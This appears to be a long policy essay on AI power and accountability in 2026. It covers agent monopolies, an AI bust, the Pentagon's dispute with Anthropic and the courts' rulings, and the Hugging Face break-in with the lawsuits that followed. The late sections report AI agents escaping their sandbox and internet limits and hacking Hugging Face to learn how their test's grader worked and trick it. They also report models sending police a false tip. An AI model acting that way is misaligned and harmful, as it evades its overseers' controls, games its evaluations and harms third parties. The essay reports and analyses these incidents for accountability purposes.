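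Colville thinks an agent monopoly could do more than overcharge shops. It would choose which news people saw, and its owner could threaten to withdraw essential services that people depended on it for. Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, also co-wrote *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), which similarly predicts that platform companies will control the first successful agents by default and use them for surveillance and to direct people's attention. But the paper adds that agents are a major opportunity to challenge today's platforms. That challenge might leave the platform economy intact, with different companies in charge.

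There is solid evidence of bundling, but the case for lock-in still rests mostly on prediction. Von Thun himself says that the market remains competitive and that many of the harms are only beginning to appear. European regulators have also acted earlier than they did with social media. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while it investigates, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, find that the EU's Digital Markets Act is surprisingly well suited to the near-term risks. If people can move an agent's memory of them as easily as they now move a phone number, the institute's forecast will probably be too gloomy, at least in Europe.

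### Whether a crash would spread power or concentrate it

Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, argues that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Some people who distrust the largest firms hope instead that a fall in AI investment will weaken them.

American railways are a reasonable precedent. Investors overbuilt them with borrowed money, and many companies went bankrupt in the panics of 1873 and 1893. The track survived, and stronger owners took it over. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's mileage. Onwurah (2026), in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, describes a similar pattern in the early 2000s. She is a British politician who worked as an engineer for a telecoms company that failed in the dot-com crash. Most such firms disappeared, she writes, while a few wealthy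 ones, such as Microsoft and Google, bought out would-be rivals.

A young AI developer may commit to buying computing power for years ahead because it expects its revenue to grow. If investors then stop lending to it, it still owes the money, and its supplier may be the only company able to rescue it. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* gives second-hand figures from the papers Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. According to these figures, Anthropic's infrastructure deals total about $657 billion, and it must pay $498 billion of that even if it never uses the capacity. Amazon and Microsoft are among the suppliers.

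The giants are less certain to have the cash this time. West cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, reports that shares in the largest cloud companies had already fallen 27 per cent from their peak. Data centres can keep running after share prices fall, but a company that has borrowed to build one may be unable to buy its competitors.

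A bust might also leave useful things behind. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don't grieve just yet* notes that the dot-com boom's unused fibre-optic cable later made internet access cheap, and suggests that idle data centres could serve medical research. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades. Open-weight models may be a better candidate, since they cost nothing to store. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests they could be the asset that outlasts a crash, if regulation supports them. The paper is otherwise pessimistic, because today's infrastructure owners can more easily take a share of their customers' earnings than earlier owners could.

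Wheeler's warning is therefore plausible, but much depends on whether competition authorities would block a takeover when the alternative was bankruptcy. They would be under pressure to approve it, especially if the failing company held military contracts.

### An index of power

Market shares measure sales, but most of the writers in this debate are worried about power. In 2025 five researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index to measure power more directly. They start from Robert Dahl's idea that power is always a relation between two parties, so they would assess a company's power over the government, for instance, separately from its power over universities.

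Each relation would have six parts. Take a technology company that wants a government to drop a bill:

| Part | What it covers | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources the company could use | Money, data, expertise |
| Means | How it uses them | Lobbying, offers of investment |
| Scope | What behaviour it can affect | Whether ministers drop the bill |
| Degree | How far it changes the odds | From 20 to 50 per cent, say |
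| Cost to the company | What the attempt costs it | Lobbyists' fees |
| Cost to the government | What giving way or refusing costs it | Angry voters, or a lost data centre |

The proposal starts with four groups: the technology sector, governments, universities and civil society. That makes 12 one-way relations between groups, each with six parts to measure, or 72 measurements in all. Under the proposal, a final version might divide the technology sector into ten groups. There would then be 13 groups, 156 relations and 936 measurements, many of them matters of judgement.

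Nobody has measured any of them yet. The designers follow a ten-step handbook for building such indices and have taken only the first step, defining the concept. For the rest they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views after each one. The experts would choose the indicators and decide how to combine them. Their decisions could change the result, because a billion dollars and the ability to pass a law have no common unit. Companies would appear to be gaining on governments if the panel gave more weight to money, but might not if it gave more weight to legal authority.

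Even a finished index would miss some of the power in this debate. Its definition covers cases where one party's wants or intentions affect what another does, and by design excludes power that comes from how a whole system is arranged. That leaves out Young's housing market and most of gradual disempowerment, where nobody need intend the result. The index also would not measure accountability. A government could score highly against a company while its own citizens had no way to question either. The index would be most useful for the claims about firms and states, where the parties are known and the question is who gets their way.

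### Market share and political power

Lobbying spending is one existing measure of companies' political effort. According to OpenSecrets, which compiles American disclosures, Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. OpenAI spent $1.76 million, nearly seven times its 2023 total. In Brussels, campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory put the technology industry's lobbying spending at €151 million a year in 2025, up by a third in two years. These sums are small for such companies and cover every subject from tax to child safety. They show that the industry wants more influence, but they don't measure whether it gained any.

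The companies also spend against one another. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. According to The Indian Express, candidates who opposed unchecked AI did well in the midterm elections that November.

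Anthropic has one of the three largest shares of the agents market, but this didn't protect it from the US government. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make the company suspend access to its newest models. The department lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations, so Anthropic could evidently bargain. Conversely, SpaceX had great power over Ukraine's army in 2022 because soldiers had no substitute for Starlink, regardless of its share of the world's internet connections.

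Competition law has begun to recognise the difference. The European Commission's guidelines of September 2026 say that a firm with less than 40 per cent of a market is unlikely to be dominant, but that lock-in or control of a set of linked products can make it dominant even with a modest share, according to Mayer Brown. Market share is an even weaker guide to political power, which depends on whether a government can do without the company and whether the company's rivals want the same thing from the government.

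Concentration is extreme in the manufacture of advanced chips and high in the computing power that AI needs. A few firms also hold most of the agents market, though it is too young to show whether they can keep it. The evidence does not show a lasting leader in AI models, and many firms build on them. The sceptic's claim that no one company controls AI is therefore well supported, but there is little support for inferring that power over AI is dispersed.

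The concentrated layers matter for accountability even if their owners never lobby. Frazier argues that only people with access to chips and computing power can do the research needed to hold AI companies to account. A university that wants to test a developer's safety claims may have to rent computing power from a company that owns part of that developer.

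## Whether the state or the firm commands: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company's market share does little to predict what happens when its government demands something it has refused to do. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, quarrelled with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. One federal court has since ruled for Anthropic and another for the Pentagon.

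The main views about unaccountable power make different predictions about such a quarrel:

| View | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Large systems leave no one to answer | Nobody can tell who made the decision, so nobody can challenge it |
| Firms and security agencies form one complex | The two sides settle quietly, or another firm takes over the work |
| Power has moved beyond any one state | The firm keeps its terms and the government has to adapt, unless the government controls the hub where the firm operates |
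| Institutions slip from human control | Competition among firms removes the limits, whatever their leaders want |
| A small group could seize power | People who command the armed forces try to get AI that will not refuse them |
| Power stays dispersed | The government finds another supplier and the firm finds other customers |

Several of these views imply that a competitor would replace Anthropic, so a replacement alone would not show which of them is right. They differ more on whether the state and the firm would act as one and whether anyone could contest the result.

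### From contract to ultimatum

The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the earlier of the two rulings, gives a detailed, mostly undisputed account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

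That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put such a clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. For example, an agency can lawfully buy commercial records of people's movements, and AI can turn them into a profile of each person, which used to require many analysts. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

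Trust worsened after an Anthropic executive asked another Pentagon supplier about Claude's part in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use, but officials still doubted that they could rely on Claude during a mission.

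Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, although the second implied that it was essential.

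Amodei refused. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

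### Two laws, two definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It needed both because one of the laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The other, section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces, covers certain sensitive military systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in a district court in San Francisco. The two laws define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words:

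| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

The San Francisco court held that section 3252 requires hostile intent, and the D.C. Circuit held that FASCSA does not. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the other court's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Suppose a company sells the army a safe that opens only in office hours, and says so in the brochure. Hardly anyone would call the company an adversary that had subverted the safe, but it did deliberately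 shape how the safe works, which counts as manipulating it if "manipulate" is read broadly.

### Retaliation or a contract dispute

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no hostile intent and that the government had punished it for criticising the administration. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his post. In a four-page memo, which the government gave as its whole rationale, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned of hidden backdoors, but the government later backed away from that claim. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems or see what users asked it.

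Lin also found that the government's conduct did not fit a real fear of sabotage. It had kept negotiating after the designation, and in April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cyber skills. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but she objected to everything it had done beyond that, particularly the order cutting Anthropic off from military contractors even for civilian work, which no law allowed.

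The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about free speech. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it favoured regulating AI. This disagreement between the courts is about the government's motive, whereas the statutory question was about Anthropic's. The wording of the two laws cannot explain the disagreement over free speech, because the First Amendment is the same in both courts.

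The courts drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Pentagon kept pursuing a deal despite Anthropic's public advocacy, and that the appeals court took this as a sign that the advocacy was not the problem. Lin thought the government would have quietly made a deal once it had made a public example of the company. Her reading fits the posts and the memo better, though she was also judging the president's and Hegseth's announcements, while the appeals court was reviewing the narrower FASCSA determination.

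### The majority and the dissent

Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant under FASCSA, so the Pentagon only had to show that its fear was reasonable. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its contract through training.

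The majority relied mainly on the argument over the overseas operation and some earlier refusals by Claude. The refusals are weak evidence about weapons. Lin's ruling discusses an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery.

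The stronger argument is that Anthropic trains each new model from the start and could in principle train one to refuse missions the company disliked. The Pentagon tests new models before using them, but tests might not reveal a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. This worry is reasonable and resembles the fear of secret loyalties in military AI, but it applies to every developer. The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the designation rested on distrust of Anthropic. By openly refusing two uses, Anthropic has arguably given its customer more warning than a company that says nothing.

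FASCSA also requires an agency to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic said the Pentagon could have ended the contract instead. The majority accepted the Pentagon's preference for a clean break over the delay and expense of checking each system that used Claude. It also doubted that the label had done much extra damage, since the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion.

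Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only the same kind of thing as the items before it. Read that way, "otherwise manipulate" means something deceptive or subversive, like the sabotage and malicious code listed beside it. She described the choice that the majority's reading gives a contractor as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

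On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, Law360). No decision had been reported by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. But on 2 December the full court declined to revisit a panel's ruling for the administration on fast-track deportations (Lotshaw 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*).

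The designation remains in force in the meantime, though its reach is uncertain. It covers only work for the Pentagon. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that by mid-October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case on accountability begins with elections. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary of war, and Congress can question both of them, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company can decide which lawful operations its product will support, it shares in military decisions without having to answer to the public for them. Michael said Anthropic told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call it in real time if it needed an exception to the two limits. No commander would want to wait for a company's permission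 during an attack. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he held that a supplier may still decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Refusing a sale is different from commanding an army, as long as the army can buy elsewhere.

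According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would barely have constrained the Pentagon. Officials could reply that they objected to a company interpreting the limits, since "mass" surveillance and "autonomous" weapons are both open to argument. But someone has to interpret "lawful" too, and often it is the government's own lawyers, sometimes in secret, as with the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, which Americans learned about from a leak.

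Anthropic argues that the ruling replaces a small private power with a much larger public one. It says in its petition that the decision "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The National Law Review article gives examples of how far the reasoning could extend. A software company that cuts off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product.

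"Virtually unchecked" is a slight exaggeration, because the secretary must put his reasons in writing, give the company a chance to respond and defend his decision in court if it sues. But he would seldom lose under the standard the D.C. Circuit applied. The court asked only whether his judgement was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law's meaning in his favour because national security was at stake.

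The appeal to elections justifies only part of what the Pentagon did. It supports ending the contract, and perhaps keeping Claude out of military work that other companies do. It doesn't justify telling those companies to stop using Claude in their civilian business. Nor does it justify punishing Anthropic for what it told newspapers, because elections can hold a government to account only if people are free to criticise it.

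### What one refusal can achieve

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" with the Pentagon, which Amodei, who as the head of a rival company was not a neutral judge, dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Other competitors later agreed to put their models on classified networks, which Anthropic had been the first leading developer to do.

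A firm's refusal can keep its own AI out of a weapon, but not another firm's. The Pentagon needed only one willing developer, whereas a plan that needs many people may fail if one of them refuses. If five developers could do the work and each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). If each had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, it would be about 3 per cent.

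The real chance may be lower still, because companies watch what happens to one another. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers still did business with the Pentagon. Developers would have more influence if they all refused the same uses, though an agreement among competitors to restrict supply could raise antitrust problems.

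The refusal still had some value because it opened a clause in a procurement contract to public debate, and the lawsuits led to the release of emails and an internal memo. If Anthropic had quietly signed, few people outside the Pentagon would have known that the limits were gone.

### Who prevailed

Neither side could command the other. The government never used the Defense Production Act to take Claude without its restrictions, and Anthropic did not get the Pentagon to accept them. Anthropic lost military work, and the Pentagon lost a model it had praised.

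The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By 20 November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war or in its supply chain. He also said Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development, although RedState's account of the appeals ruling lists it among the uses Anthropic allowed.

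Anthropic had feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but on 19 November it listed on the stock market at a value that CNBC put at almost $2 trillion. An early injunction from Lin had limited the damage, and most of Anthropic's customers were civilian. A company that relies heavily on government contracts, as Palantir does, would have lost more by refusing the Pentagon.

The theory that state and firms have merged into a single complex explains these events poorly, because the Pentagon and Anthropic had different interests, pursued them in public and damaged each other. Its defenders reply that other suppliers took over the work, but this doesn't help them much, because we would expect the same if power stayed dispersed. People who think power stays dispersed, however, underrate how much pressure one very large customer can put on each supplier separately.

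The claim that nobody can be found to answer for what happened fails more clearly, because the president and the secretary of war announced their decisions under their own names and a court then examined their reasons. The dispute gives some support to concern about small groups abusing power, since the head of state and his appointee demanded AI that no supplier could limit. But a commander with no wish to abuse power would also want equipment that works when he needs it. Competition helped remove the limits, as theorists of gradual disempowerment would expect, though officials demanded this rather than drifting into it.

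### People with no place in court

For Anthropic, the courts worked as a forum in Bovens's sense, and one of them imposed consequences. Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after suing, while many people accused by Michigan's benefits software waited years. It helped that Anthropic could afford excellent lawyers and that there was no doubt about who had harmed it.

The people Claude might help to watch or kill were not parties to either lawsuit. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the military's needs in wartime against the "risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That was a natural comparison between the two parties' interests, but it left out everyone else. Two civil liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union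 and the Center for Democracy and Technology, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Such a brief can inform judges, but it does not give the groups a right to demand evidence or to appeal.

These people would struggle to bring a case of their own. Americans would face the same problem of proof as the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, and foreigners whom an autonomous weapon might target would have even less chance. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have left the protection of both groups to a company's terms of service, and Anthropic had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions during the negotiations.

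### Other countries and other quarrels

The United States is an unusual test of whether a state can command an AI firm, because nearly all the leading developers outside China are based there. It can threaten a company's other business and quickly find a replacement. Australia has neither option with Amazon, the provider of its top-secret cloud, and Ukraine had neither with SpaceX over Starlink in 2022. A smaller government in a dispute with its supplier might well have to accept the supplier's terms. In China, the Communist Party would probably prevail, as it did over Alibaba.

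Anthropic is also an unusual company. It says that giving up its limits would undermine the purpose its founders created it for, and it was rich enough to withstand losing a large customer. A developer short of money might have signed in January.

The case is also a poor guide to what happens when a government and a developer agree. The evidence about Anthropic became public because the company and the Pentagon disagreed and Anthropic sued. OpenAI had no reason to sue over a contract it had accepted, so no judge examined the terms.

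## Whether anyone was made to answer in 2026, and which remedies could reach this power

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon never came before a judge, but a state and a non-profit group have sued the company over a break-in by its AI agents. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI has since written about agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed". If automation lets powerful organisations escape blame, OpenAI should have escaped it here.

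### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had no permission to use the internet and were supposed to work separately. They got round both limits and, between 10 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's servers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated marker scored their test so they could trick it. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

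People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one team saw agents using the internet. An alert in June did not halt the test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal system. The security team repaired it, but the leaders responsible did not know what the first team had seen in May, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly a day later.

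Nobody in this account decided to attack Hugging Face. The people who saw the early signs were not in charge of the repair, and those in charge had not understood the signs. This is a fairly ordinary case of the problem of many hands. A court may not need to solve that problem, though, because OpenAI ran the test and can answer for it as a company.

### Who explained, and who set the questions

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a review overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. It explained itself in a 37-page report published on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published 91 pages of their own. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent.

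But OpenAI had asked the outsiders to study only 7 to 13 July. That week covers most of the attack but not May and June, when people at OpenAI missed the warnings, so the outsiders could say much more about how the agents behaved than about how managers did. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

In Bovens's terms, this was mostly explanation without a forum, since journalists could ask questions but OpenAI could decline to answer. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, tried to change that by demanding internal messages and the reasons for leaders' decisions by 1 October. He also complained that the outside investigators had seen too little, and asked Sam Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

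Other officials used subpoenas, which are legally binding demands. Alabama's attorney general issued one while investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long, and the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

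The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack somebody. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, he also belongs to a White House task force that seems more interested in keeping American industry ahead than in regulating it. Under its general law against unfair and deceptive practices, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it.

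### Two lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group in New York, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation, and asks for no damages. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says it has the right to sue because it had to spend money and staff time dealing with the hack. A court may or may not accept that argument.

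According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, the complaint relies partly on a California law called AB 316. Under this law, a company can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own. That rules out the excuse that FAST Enterprises came close to making in Michigan when it said its software was not a person. To hold OpenAI liable, LASST must still show that the company broke some other law.

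California's anti-hacking statute generally requires that someone *knowingly* entered a system without permission. Probably nobody at OpenAI knew, but one of the agents, in reasoning that OpenAI published, described what it was doing as "arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written that, a court might well treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. It is an open question whether a court would do the same for software, and AB 316 does not settle it.

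California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided much of this difficulty by suing OpenAI on 16 November over what people at the company did before the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a whole community.

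The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made only 27 of these cases public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng. Most of the cases may have been minor, but the figure came out only because an official who had the power to demand it asked for it. Bonta says the company still answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

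OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

### Whether there were consequences

The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, a commentary published after the November elections, goes too far in claiming that the hacking incidents "had no consequences" apart from an investigation in Australia. By then the FTC and Alabama had issued subpoenas and LASST had sued. OpenAI had also chosen to lock away the model that led the attack and delay the training of other models.

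The claim is closer to the truth about penalties. So far there has been no fine, settlement or judgement over the break-in. OpenAI did agree in 2026 to pay the Justice Department $3.2 million, but Law360's *OpenAI To Pay $3.2M In DOJ Visa Worker Bias Settlement* shows that this was for discrimination in hiring. Bovens's definition requires only that consequences be possible, and for OpenAI they clearly are. It is being held to account at the usual slow pace of American courts. California counties and cities sued paint manufacturers in 2000 for creating a public nuisance with lead paint, and the case ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

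The commentary adds that a human employee who had done the same thing would face criminal charges. That is probably right, and the case of Robert Morris explains why OpenAI's staff have not been charged. In 1988 Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread through the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He had not meant to damage anything, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers. OpenAI's researchers lacked that intent, because they meant their agents to stay inside the test.

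Even if California wins, the fine could be trivial. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. There are two named defendants, so if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in that much in about five minutes. But courts sometimes count every misleading statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at only $1,250 per violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests models. The change to testing would probably matter more to everyone else.

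Neither suit seeks damages for the people whose datasets the agents reached. Those people could sue for themselves, but they would need to show what harm the intrusion had done them.

### When other companies do the same

Anthropic has had similar incidents. It disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In October its models tried to get into government websites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget. The FTC is investigating both companies, but California has sued only OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesman complains that the suit singles the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified.

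Saying that other companies do the same is a poor legal defence, but it is a reasonable point about remedies, because a court order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to run the same tests. They might stop in response to the order, but a law would be more reliable.

If several developers hired the same contractor to run their tests, one mistake by that contractor could let all their agents escape. AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the AI, but the developer can still argue that another company was partly at fault. A harmed firm might then struggle again to establish who was responsible.

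### What each remedy assumes

Remedies are based on different assumptions about where power lies. Disclosure laws and audits are based on the idea that developers are powerful because they know things outsiders don't. Liability treats the company as a single actor that can pay, whoever inside it made the mistake. Competition law is based on the idea that a company has power when its customers lack alternatives, and public ownership on the idea that power comes from owning shares. Requiring several people to approve a decision is meant to stop one person from misusing a system.

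| Remedy | Who answers | Forum | Sanction | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies | Their boards and outside auditors | None in law | September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 (disclosure) | Large AI developers | Attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (disclosure) | Large AI developers | Attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
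| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that supply the models | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 for fines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | National courts | Compensation | Products sold from 9 December 2026 |
| Durbin–Hawley bill (product liability) | AI companies | Courts | Damages | Not law |
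| EU Digital Markets Act | Designated gatekeepers | European Commission | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences | March 2024 for most duties |
| Public equity stakes | Company boards | Government as shareholder | Voting out directors | Proposal only |
| EU rule on two human checks of biometric matches | Suppliers and users of the software | National regulators | Fines | December 2027 |

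### Promises and audits

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. They promised internal controls and independent audits. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company simply for ignoring it.

A company's public promise may still have some legal effect. The FTC has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and California is using similar reasoning against OpenAI's assurances about its testing. A regulator can bring such a case against a company that announces safeguards and does not build them, but not against one that promises nothing, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

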